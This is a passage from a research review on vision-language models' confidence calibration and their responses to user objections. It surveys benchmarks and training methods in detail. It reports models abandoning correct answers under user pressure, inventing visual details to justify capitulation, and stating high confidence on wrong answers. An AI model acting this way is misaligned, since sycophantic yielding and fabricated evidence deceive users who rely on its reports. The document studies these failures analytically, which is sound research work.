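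Du and colleagues found that confidence can stay level even when the answers change. They added more and more noise to the parts of pictures that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence barely moved. The model's probabilities were probably just as concentrated on the new wrong answers as on the old right ones, so users would get no warning.

Averaging may make confidence look more stable than it is. Du and colleagues averaged confidence over every token of the response, and much of a worked solution is algebra and connecting words. A sharp drop at the one token that gives an angle in a diagram could disappear in the average.

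They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy pictures, rewarding it for being more confident about the clean one. After training, adding noise lowered its confidence about four times as much as before on MATH-Vision, a set of competition math problems with pictures. But on the original pictures, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, only fell from 0.646 to 0.622. Since the trained model answered just 26% of these problems correctly, an ECE that high means it was still extremely overconfident. Weak sensitivity to the picture is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence on that test.

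### Scores that reward guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this is why confident falsehoods persist through the later stages of training. Developers want their models to do well on such tests, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

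Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the test deducts m points for a wrong answer:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × m

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer whenever the expected score is above zero. Without a deduction, that is always the case unless the model has no chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and setting the deduction to t / (1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (Their paper gives 2, which doesn't match the formula.)

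Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions and is right on 95% of the 60 clear pictures but 30% of the 40 crowded ones.

| Strategy | Score with no deduction | Score with a deduction of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 69 | −24 |
| Say "I don't know" to the crowded pictures | 57 | 48 |

A company that chose between these strategies by accuracy alone would pick the one that guesses. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used text benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining, and distinguishes three levels at which this can matter, including training and model release. Developers may use a benchmark's questions in reinforcement learning, which directly trains the model to guess. If they choose which models to release based on the scores, they favour guessing even if nobody trained on the questions.

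The argument has been influential, and a later version appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But it concerns language models in general, and only part of it applies to perception. Kalai and colleagues trace many factual errors to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of cups in a photograph isn't arbitrary like a birthday, because the photograph shows it.

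A miscount is closer to another example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The paper classes this as a poor-model error, meaning that the model isn't suited to the task, and reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could count letters reliably. That label doesn't explain why a vision-language model is poor at counting cups.

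The argument about scoring applies better to multimodal models, since most of the visual benchmarks described so far also give no credit for abstaining. It is most plausible when the evidence needed to answer is missing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model can answer every question correctly, because some are unanswerable, but a model can always abstain. Training a model on tests that never reward abstention does little to teach it to abstain, which could help explain why models make up what happened behind a wall.

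Scoring is a weaker explanation of confident errors about things in plain view. A model can benefit from abstaining only if it has some indication that it may be wrong. On VLMBias, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 91% confidence on average. If they acted on that figure, they would answer even when each error cost 9 points, a penalty that favors answering only above 90% confidence. Changing the scoring would not help them until their confidence was more accurate.

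This kind of scoring also doesn't explain why a guess sounds certain. "Probably four" would usually get the same mark as "four", so a model could guess on every question and still express doubt. GPT-4's calibration dropped after reinforcement learning, which fits the argument, but that training also rewarded answers that people preferred, and people may prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper has proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model express its uncertainty more accurately.

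Such an experiment would also need to distinguish abstention caused by uncertainty from abstention caused by the wording of the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, notes that both can cause a model to abstain.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If rewards cause the overconfidence, rewarding accurate confidence should help. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) tried this with pictures. The method trains a model to describe the picture, reason about it, answer, and then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for its confidence in the description and one for its confidence in the reasoning. A single score can't show whether low confidence comes from the description or the reasoning.

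The method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean:

c = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

Here v is the visual confidence and r is the reasoning confidence. The lower score counts for more, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, not the ordinary average of 0.6. Apart from weights on the terms, the reward is:

Reward = a − (c − a)² − (v − s)²

The value of a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term is that answer's Brier score, which rewards accurate confidence.

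The last term compares the visual confidence with s, an estimate of how certain the model's perception is. The descriptions weren't labeled as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues hid a random 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. The estimate is high if the probabilities changed a lot and the model had been sure of each word when it saw the whole image. This gave the model a useful but rough training signal, which distinguished correct from incorrect descriptions, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, with an AUROC of 0.746.

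The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

(The text of the paper gives the larger model's starting ECE as 0.204, but the table of results has 0.401.)

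Much of the fall in ECE could come from higher accuracy alone. Before training, the smaller model's confidence averaged about 94%. If it had stayed there while accuracy rose to 72.7%, ECE would have halved to about 0.21, a drop equal to roughly two thirds of the actual improvement. Other training methods raised accuracy nearly as much, with the best reaching 70.4% and 73.1%. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model had learned something about its own errors, because higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise AUROC.

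Xiao and colleagues found that asking for two confidence scores instead of one barely reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by itself, from 0.167 with an existing method that trains a single score to 0.164. ECE fell to 0.121 when they added the reward for visual confidence, and to 0.098 when they also increased the penalty for uncertain words in descriptions that led to wrong answers.

The trained model's confidence also dropped more when the picture was missing. When the pictures were removed from DynaMath, a set of maths problems, the original Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70. After VL-Calibration training, it fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

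### Whether stated confidence draws on the reasoning

A model could achieve these results by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without checking its description or reasoning for the current question. Yang, Han and colleagues argued in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) that this is largely what happens. They tested several calibration methods, including VL-Calibration, on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL.

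One experiment compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after replacing the model's description of the picture with another. The probabilities showed almost no change in about 40% of comparisons for the original 4B model and in 82% to 90% for the version with VL-Calibration training.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Yang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the replacements to keep them consistent with the picture and with the same final answer. Confidence should stay the same when one accurate description replaces another.

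The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning and answer, then blocked it from using some or all of that reasoning when it gave its confidence. Its confidence fell a little as they hid more of the reasoning, up to 75%, but rose again when they hid all of it.

The model may still use its reasoning despite the rise in confidence. Hiding three quarters of the words at random leaves disconnected fragments, which could reduce confidence more than having no reasoning. With all the reasoning hidden, the model still had the picture, the question and its answer, and could judge the answer from those.

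The third test used the model's own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me recheck". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before each expression and again at the end of the sentence, and found no systematic drop. In one example, the original model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. The lack of an average drop is harder to interpret, because rechecking can also confirm a result or correct a mistake, and confidence should then rise.

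To put numbers on the problem, they introduced the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where "trajectory" means the description, reasoning and answer that come before the confidence score. It has two forms:

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the reasoning visible − confidence with it hidden)

TGS-pair = average of (confidence after a correct trajectory − confidence after a flawed one)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. TGS-self and TGS-pair can each range from −1 to 1. A TGS-self near zero means hiding the reasoning makes little difference to confidence on average, and a negative one means hiding it raises confidence. For TGS-pair, the flawed trajectories contain one deliberate error, such as a wrong count in the description, a mistake in the arithmetic or a wrong final answer. These errors give the model a reason to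 be less confident, unlike the swapped descriptions.

| Model | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with VL-Calibration | −0.018 | 0.065 |

An inserted error lowered confidence by only five to eight percentage points on average, and errors in the description had the least effect. Hiding all the reasoning raised confidence above its original level only in the models trained with VL-Calibration, by one or two points. For the 4B model, that rise is too small to distinguish from zero.

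A perfect judge wouldn't score 1 on TGS-pair either. The inserted errors are small, changing a median of 1.6% of the words in a description, and another 8B model used as a check picked out the faulty description only 75.5% of the time. When the error is in the description or reasoning, the final answer is still right, so a model that can verify the answer from the picture has good reason to stay confident. This justification doesn't apply to VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself.

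The two papers are compatible. VL-Calibration makes stated confidence a better guide to which answers are right, at least on the benchmarks Xiao and colleagues used. But that confidence seems to depend mostly on the question, the picture as a whole and the answer, and much less on whether the description is correct. That would also explain why removing the picture had a large effect while a false detail in the description had little.

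Most of these benchmarks consist of mathematical diagrams and similar problems, and the gains shrink on more ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller test on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in everyday scenes. VL-Calibration training raised the 4B model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.223 and lowered the 8B model's from 0.338 to 0.246. AUROC fell by 0.01 for both. The 8B model's TGS-pair dropped from 0.145 to 0.011, so inserted errors barely affected its confidence after the training.

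The masking experiments used small open models, but the stated confidence of commercial models can be just as misleading. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked four models whether pieces of legal evidence were real or AI-generated and how confident they were, apparently on a seven-point scale. The models' average confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8, compared with 5.18 for people. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5, but only 29% of the time when it gave the far more common rating of 7. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy likewise fell from 72% to 55%.

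GPT-5.1's 29% accuracy on a choice between two options is worse than guessing, so its confident errors can't be random. Its answers may have depended on how realistic the evidence looked, in which case the most convincing fakes would get the most confident wrong answers.

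## What happens when a user says the answer is wrong

If a model says that a dog in an image has four legs and the user can count five, the user can object. Users also miscount, so objecting improves the model's answers only if the model changes its wrong answers and keeps its right ones.

### Four outcomes

A message telling a model that its answer is wrong is corrective feedback if the answer was wrong and misleading feedback if it was right. The model can keep or change its answer in either case.

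| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading feedback | Right answer kept | Right answer given up (sycophancy) |
| Wrong answer, corrective feedback | Wrong answer kept (stubbornness) | Wrong answer fixed |

A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, for example by changing its count of legs from four to six when both are wrong. A correction rate counts only the errors that the model fixed.

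Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A user then objects to every answer, suggesting the right answer for the 40 questions the model got wrong and a wrong answer for the other 60.

| Model | Errors fixed (of 40) | Right answers lost (of 60) | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Never yields | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Yields mostly when the user is right | 30 | 6 | 84 |

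The last column follows from two rates:

Right at the end = 60 × (1 − s) + 40 × c

When a user objects, a model gives up a share s of its right answers and fixes a share c of its errors. A model that always yields has c = 1 and would rank first on a test with only corrective feedback, while a model that never yields has s = 0 and would rank first on a test with only misleading feedback. Neither test alone shows whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one.

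Few users object to everything. If this user had objected to all 40 errors but to only six of the right answers, the model that always yields would finish with 94 right answers. How much a model should yield therefore depends on how well the user can judge the answer. Someone looking at a clear photograph of a dog can reliably correct an answer about its legs, unlike a blind user who asked because they couldn't check.

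### What an objection tells the model

Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out that answer but gives no other information. On a yes/no question, only the correct answer remains, so a model that switches will be right even if it ignores the picture. With four options, a model that picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. On an open question about a count, the neighbouring numbers are the obvious next guesses, and many altered pictures differ from the usual count by exactly one.

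A hint such as "look at the hind legs" tests perception better, since the model still has to find the extra leg. But a hint can also give away the answer. A model that answered "four" can guess "five" from "one leg is partly hidden" without finding the leg.

If the user says "there are five legs", the model can agree by copying the number, so its agreement doesn't show that it now sees the fifth leg. A tester could ask where the extra leg is, or say "there are six legs" instead and see whether the model accepts that just as readily.

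In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) tested models with 2,003 questions about 751 images, asking each question without a hint, with a right hint and with a wrong one. One puzzle picture shows a parking space numbered 87, and the wrong hint is 78. On the puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with right hints and 3% with wrong ones. It evidently repeated the user's answer almost every time, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well it reads images.

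Across all the images, the models differed much more in how they handled wrong hints than in how they handled right ones. Rahman and colleagues report the changes as shares of all questions. Dividing by each model's own errors and right answers gives these approximate rates:

| Model | Errors fixed by a right hint | Right answers lost to a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 11% |
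| Qwen-VL-Max | 49% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 29% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 46% | 48% |

Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model, followed right and wrong hints about equally often. GPT-5 fixed nearly as large a share of its errors as Janus-Pro did and abandoned far fewer right answers, which is good evidence that it checked the hints against something, whether the picture or its general knowledge. But the hints came with the question, so the models had no earlier answer to reconsider, and a model that follows a hint in a question might still stand by an answer it has already given.

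### Right answers given up

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-SY, a benchmark with 150 four-option questions for each of ten visual tasks, including counting and judging positions. Once the conversation contains the right answer, the user asks the model to choose a particular wrong one, in a suggestive, polite or blunt tone.

LLaVA-1.5 abandoned 94.6% of its correct answers on average. The commercial models of the time did better but were more sensitive to the user's tone, and they abandoned counts more readily than most other answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V abandoned 34.7% of its correct counts when the user suggested another number, 58.7% when the user disagreed politely and 81.3% when the user was blunt. The corresponding averages over all ten tasks were 30.9%, 30.6% and 56.8%. Google's Gemini abandoned 90.7% of its correct counts when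 the user was blunt.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem a little. Each single-task rate corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, which suggests that all 150 were counted, even though LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered only 84.7% of the questions correctly by itself. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have written the right answer into the conversation even where the model would have chosen another, and a model that drops an answer it wouldn't have given isn't really yielding to the user.

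Newer models have the same weakness with video. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built the GasVideo-1000 benchmark from 1,013 questions that two people had checked for clear answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 68.8% correctly, then gave up 54.8% of those right answers when the user contradicted it. The large open model Qwen3-VL-235B gave up 71.9% of its right answers.

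Both models gave in more often on multiple-choice questions than on open ones (for Gemini 3 Pro, 73.9% against 36.1%). This may be partly because the user asserted one of the wrong options on multiple-choice questions, which gave the model another answer to switch to, but only denied the right answer on open ones.

The models also made up evidence for their new answers. Qwen3-VL first answered, correctly, that a woman in purple had short hair. After the user denied it, the model apologised and described strands of hair falling past her shoulders. For another video, it retracted a correct observation and attributed the supposed error to poor lighting and motion blur. Such details would look like independent confirmation to a user who had honestly misread the video.

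Tang and colleagues then added an instruction to base every answer on the video and to ignore false feedback. The share of right answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave up fell to 8.7%, but Qwen3-VL's share fell only to 64.0%. Even with the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro gave up 14.9% of its right answers when the feedback appealed to authority ("The professor said your answer is incorrect").

The 8.7% is impressive, but it covers only misleading feedback. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether Gemini 3 Pro would accept a correction on the roughly three in ten questions it got wrong. An instruction that warns a model about false feedback could easily make it dismiss true feedback too.

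The same gap affects the results on ViSE, a benchmark of 367 videos and 6,367 multiple-choice questions that Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flattery in Motion*. They tested seven kinds of pressure, from asking "Are you sure?" to firmly endorsing a wrong answer. The models gave up right answers at average rates ranging from 13.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 38.0%.

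These are worst-case figures, because Zhou and colleagues kept the videos on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given up right answers and resisted corrections. This selection also exaggerates the gap between that model, which gave up 44.9% of right answers, and the versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which gave up 18.9% and 15.3%. Size probably still helped somewhat, since the larger of two InternVL 2.5 models also gave up fewer right answers than the smaller one (21.0% against 30.3%). But size is a poor guide to how a model handles objections, because on MM-SY the larger model in each of two pairs tended to yield more.

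Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check its answer against the video again raised the average rate at which it agreed with the user under pressure from 44.9% to 52.8%. Changing its internal activity to suppress agreement with the user cut the rate to 19.5%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the same method cut the rate to zero for five of the seven kinds of pressure. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, but a model that had stopped changing its answers would also score zero, and their main results don't include cases where the user corrects a wrong answer.

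### Wrong answers fixed

In MM-SY's correction tests, LLaVA-1.5 accepted the right answer 98.6% of the time when the user supplied it, but fixed only 3.0% of its errors when the user gave a hint without the answer. LLaVA-1.5 comes close to the always-yielding model in the worked example, and its near-perfect correction rate mostly reflects its sycophancy.

InternVL-1.5, a larger open model, also accepted 98.6% of supplied answers, and it fixed 33.0% of its errors when given a hint without the answer. Li and colleagues take the 33.0% as a sign of moderate helpfulness. But if the hint told the model that its first choice was wrong, guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3%. The model may have switched to another option without perceiving the picture any better.

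In *InterFeedback*, Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of different kinds of corrective feedback. They gave ten open models questions from two benchmarks, mostly mathematics with diagrams and university-level problems. For each model, they kept only the questions that it got wrong and a stronger model got right. They then used the stronger model to tell the weaker one that its answer was wrong, with or without an explanation.

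When GPT-4o gave the feedback on the mathematics questions, adding an explanation raised the share of errors that LLaVA-OneVision-7B fixed from 18.0% to 36.2%, and InternVL2-8B's share from 41.2% to 49.6%. Qwen2-VL-7B fixed 66.8% with an explanation and 72.2% without one. Poor explanations could do harm. When the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the feedback, MiniCPM-V fixed 25.4% of its errors after being told only that its answer was wrong, but 16.6% after an explanation. Each model had its own set of questions, so these rates can't be used to rank the models.

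Zhao and colleagues also had one trained person give feedback to four commercial models on 120 tasks, 80 of them visual logic puzzles. After an error, the person gave a simple hint, then a fuller one if the model was still wrong, and finally the answer with an explanation. The table shows at which stage each model fixed its errors.

| Model | After a simple hint | After a fuller hint | Only after the answer |
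|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 30.6% | 32.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 39.1% | 18.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 19.8% | 43.2% |

Most of the tasks had four options. A model that ignored the hints and crossed off each rejected option would fix a third of its original errors at each step, or 67% after two steps. The real models fixed between 57% and 68% in two steps, so the hints may have helped very little beyond telling them the answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues suspected this from individual conversations. In two runs on one puzzle, o1 started with different answers, received the same feedback and moved to the same wrong option both times, apparently working through the choices.

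This comparison is rough because some of the tasks weren't multiple-choice and a third weren't visual puzzles. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison still shows why a test of correction needs a baseline for guessing, which none of these correction rates includes.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Developers can train a model not to yield too easily. Li and colleagues tried two methods on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-1.5. In fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 1,000 example conversations, mixed into its ordinary training data. In preference training, it learned from 10,000 examples to favour a good reply over a bad one. Both sets included conversations in which the user was right and the model should accept the correction.

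In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked models yes/no questions and challenged the answers more mildly, with replies such as "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." They first fine-tuned models on examples in which the user was wrong and the model kept its answer. They then tried "reflective tuning", using 30,000 examples in which the model describes the picture, considers whether the user is misleading or correcting it, and then answers.

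The last column of the table applies each pair of rates to the earlier example of 60 right answers and 40 errors, assuming the user objects to all 100 answers. A model that ignored every objection would score 60.

| Test and model | Training | Errors fixed | Right answers lost | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SY, LLaVA-1.5 | None | 98.6% | 94.6% | 43 |
| | Fine-tuning | 42.1% | 25.4% | 62 |
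| | Preference training | 1.7% | 5.4% | 57 |
| MM-SY, InternVL-1.5 | None | 98.6% | 90.6% | 45 |
| | Fine-tuning | 19.2% | 18.2% | 57 |
| | Preference training | 29.7% | 13.2% | 64 |
| Yes/no, Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 34.4% | 13.0% | 66 |
| | Fine-tuning | 6.2% | 0.55% | 62 |
| | Reflective tuning | 28.9% | 3.5% | 69 |
| Yes/no, LLaVA-1.5 | None | 41.7% | 19.3% | 65 |
| | Fine-tuning | 2.2% | 0.55% | 61 |
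| | Reflective tuning | 25.2% | 6.6% | 66 |

In every case, training that made a model less sycophantic also made it more stubborn. The most extreme example is LLaVA-1.5 after preference training, which kept nearly all its answers when challenged, both right and wrong. It would score very well on a test that used only misleading feedback. Including examples of justified corrections in the training data evidently didn't prevent the stubbornness.

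After reflective tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B lost about a quarter as many right answers as before and still fixed most of the errors it had been fixing. Considering the user's message seems to matter, since the share of errors fixed fell to 10.2% when Pi and colleagues left that step out. Prompting the model to go through the steps without the tuning made it give in to the user more often, whether its first answer was right or wrong. It fixed 60.0% of errors and lost 35.1% of right answers. The extra writing increased the time for 1,200 questions from 2 minutes and 9 seconds to 7 minutes and 39 seconds.

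The gain in the last column is small, however, at three points for Qwen2-VL-7B and one for LLaVA-1.5. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the user is wrong. Because the questions were yes/no, a model that fixed an error may have only accepted the objection, with no better idea of what was in the picture.

LLaVA-1.5 gave up 94.6% of its right answers on MM-SY but only 19.3% in the yes/no test. The MM-SY user asked for a specific wrong option, while the user in the yes/no test only expressed doubt or an unsure opinion. A sycophancy rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the objection was worded.

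Li and colleagues also tried increasing models' attention to the picture, without any training. In LLaVA-1.5, doing this in the upper half of the layers cut the share of right answers lost from 94.6% to 64.4% and raised the share of errors the model fixed without being given the answer from 3.0% to 10.3%. This is one of the few changes that improved both rates, though 10.3% is still well below chance for three options. The model also accepted fewer supplied answers (67.0%), as one would expect if it had begun to compare them with the picture.

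### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

ChatGPT kept to its answer of ten minutes no matter how often Husk objected, while many of the models discussed above abandoned correct answers the first time they were challenged. Text-only experiments offer an explanation of how the same model can have both faults, but nobody has yet shown that it applies to images.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice supposedly from a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The researchers had invented the second model, so they could vary its advice and accuracy freely. They also controlled whether the first model could see its earlier answer.

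Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its choice 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The question and the advice were the same in both cases, so seeing its earlier answer made the model less likely to change its choice. In an ordinary chat, the earlier answer is always visible.

Criticism had the opposite effect. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the rules of probability give its new confidence:

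New confidence = p × (1 − a) / [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a]

Under Bayes' rule, if a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model should drop to 63% confidence and keep its answer. If the same adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which Bayes' rule can't explain.

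A model can stick with an answer simply because it already gave it, or drop one because the user objected. Which it does may depend mostly on the wording of the objection and the model's training, and little on the picture. Pi and colleagues offer some support for this. When they replaced pictures with written descriptions that contained the answer, models changed their answers less often in response to the user's opinion. For GPT-4o, the share of answers that changed fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. They conclude that models are less sure of what they see than of what they read. The comparison favours text, though, because the description states the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the picture.

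Detailed and accurate feedback doesn't reliably get models to correct their wrong answers, even in text. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each error, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

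Accuracy rose quickly for two to four attempts and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models ended 15% to 25% below the level they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models could have found the answer by elimination after three wrong answers, but they often repeated the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as the cause, so lowering a model's stated confidence may not make it easier to correct.

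Some apparent corrections also have nothing to do with the feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared second attempts at text tasks with and without the user's comments. On real conversations, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comments and 89% with them, while a small model resolved 26% without them and 53% with them. Feedback helped, but without the no-comment condition, the large model's entire 89% would have looked like its effect. Most of the visual studies above lack this control, so models might have fixed some of the same errors if the user had simply asked again.

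*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice text questions, along with expressions of doubt, appeals to authority, and right and wrong suggestions. The assistants varied considerably, and those that readily changed their answers were not necessarily good at accepting only the right suggestions.

### Corrections to counts, positions and durations

None of these studies tested whether a leading model released in 2026 fixes a wrong count, position or duration when a user rightly objects. MM-SY reports separate results for counting, but only for misleading feedback and for models from 2023 and 2024. GasVideo-1000 includes newer models and some questions about counts, spatial relations and the order of events, but it tests only misleading feedback. ViSE and GasVideo-1000 include questions about what happened in a video and in what order, but neither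 reports how models respond to objections about how long something lasted.

The altered animals in VLMBias would suit a test of how models respond to correction. After a model answered "four" for a five-legged dog, the user would, in separate conversations, say only that the answer was wrong, direct the model to the hind legs, or supply the number five. Repeating these objections after correct answers about ordinary dogs would measure sycophancy. A model that accepted "five" for both dogs would just be copying the user. Asking the model to mark each leg on the picture would help show whether it had found the extra one.

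Distances and durations would need a different score, because the four outcomes assume that an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model estimates a gap at 4 metres, the true distance is 2.5, and the user says it looks more like 2. If the model moves to 2.6, it has improved on both estimates. If it moves to 2, it is closer than before but may only have copied the user's number. A useful test would measure how far the estimate moves toward the truth, and whether it changes just as much when the user's figure is bad.

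## Whether looking again, tools or further training fix the errors

A model asked to look again often replies that it has done so, but in the common design it gets no new view of the picture. Even if the software runs the vision encoder again, the same picture produces the same numbers. The language model may use those numbers better on the second attempt, but if the encoder has merged two cups into one, reconsidering won't separate them. To get new visual evidence, the system has to process a different version of the picture, such as an enlarged crop.

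A correction also normally lasts only as long as the conversation. If a user gets a model to answer correctly that a dog in a photograph has five legs, the model doesn't change, and the next user who uploads the photograph will probably get the original wrong answer. Preventing the error in later conversations requires further training.

### Reconsidering in words

Vo and colleagues tried two simple remedies on VLMBias. Telling five models to answer only from what was visible, not from prior knowledge, raised their average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.27 points from double-checking, but o4-mini gained only 0.36. Most of the pictures were altered, so these results don't show how often asking a model to double-check would make it abandon a correct answer about an unaltered picture.

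More attempts wouldn't have helped much either. In five runs, o4-mini got 30% of the questions right at least once, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23%. Even perfect selection among the five answers couldn't have raised their accuracy above those figures.

Vo and colleagues also gave the models more guidance on the animals with an extra leg, either telling them to locate each leg before counting or showing them a four-legged and a five-legged animal with the correct counts.

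| Guidance | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Locate each leg, then count | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Two labelled examples | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Two examples with "verified" labels | 2.6% | 23.8% |
| The same, plus a hint that the number of legs is unusual | 8.3% | 60.8% |

The hint gives away much of the answer, which weakens GPT-4.1's 60.8% as evidence that it saw the extra leg. Every altered animal had exactly one leg too many, and one of the examples showed such an animal, so a model could add one to the usual number without finding the extra leg. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but nearly four fifths of its answers were some other wrong number. It had stopped relying on its prior but still couldn't count the legs. Some of its replies expressed doubt about whether the labels on the examples were right.

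Asking a model to check its work assumes that it can recognise a mistake in its own reasoning. Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Sherlock*, tested this by having a separate language model alter an influential step in the first half of a reasoning model's solution, then letting the reasoning model continue from there. The two open models tested, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, fell to about 25% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing.

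Only about one continuation in ten contained a word such as "wait", "however" or "check", which the researchers counted as a sign of reflection. On 1,000 mathematical questions with pictures, LLaVA-CoT produced 104 such continuations and reached the right answer in 27.9% of them. VL-Rethinker produced 94 and was right in 63.8%. VL-Rethinker seems able to recover fairly often once it reflects, but it rarely reflects. The word search is a crude measure because "however" can introduce an ordinary contrast, and a model can change course without using any such word.

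Ding and Zhang also asked the models to revise finished answers, with or without criticism from another model. Neither approach reliably improved accuracy, and final accuracy was about the same whichever model wrote the criticism.

Forcing a model to reflect doesn't help much more. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to the end of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers and let it continue. The model corrected a wrong answer on 0.3% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 0.2%. Since it had been wrong on about 20% of the questions, it fixed roughly one error in 70.

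Long reasoning can make a model misread a picture it first read correctly. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three open reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose with early reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the picture, accuracy fell more than two points from its peak.

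GPT-5 classed 55% of the errors made by one of these models, Vision-R1, as misreadings of the picture and 33% as faulty logic. For about a third of the misreadings, Vision-R1 had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. That share exaggerates what stopping early could achieve, because one right answer across several stopping points was enough to count. Tian and colleagues call it a loose measure, and a user wouldn't know in advance where to stop.

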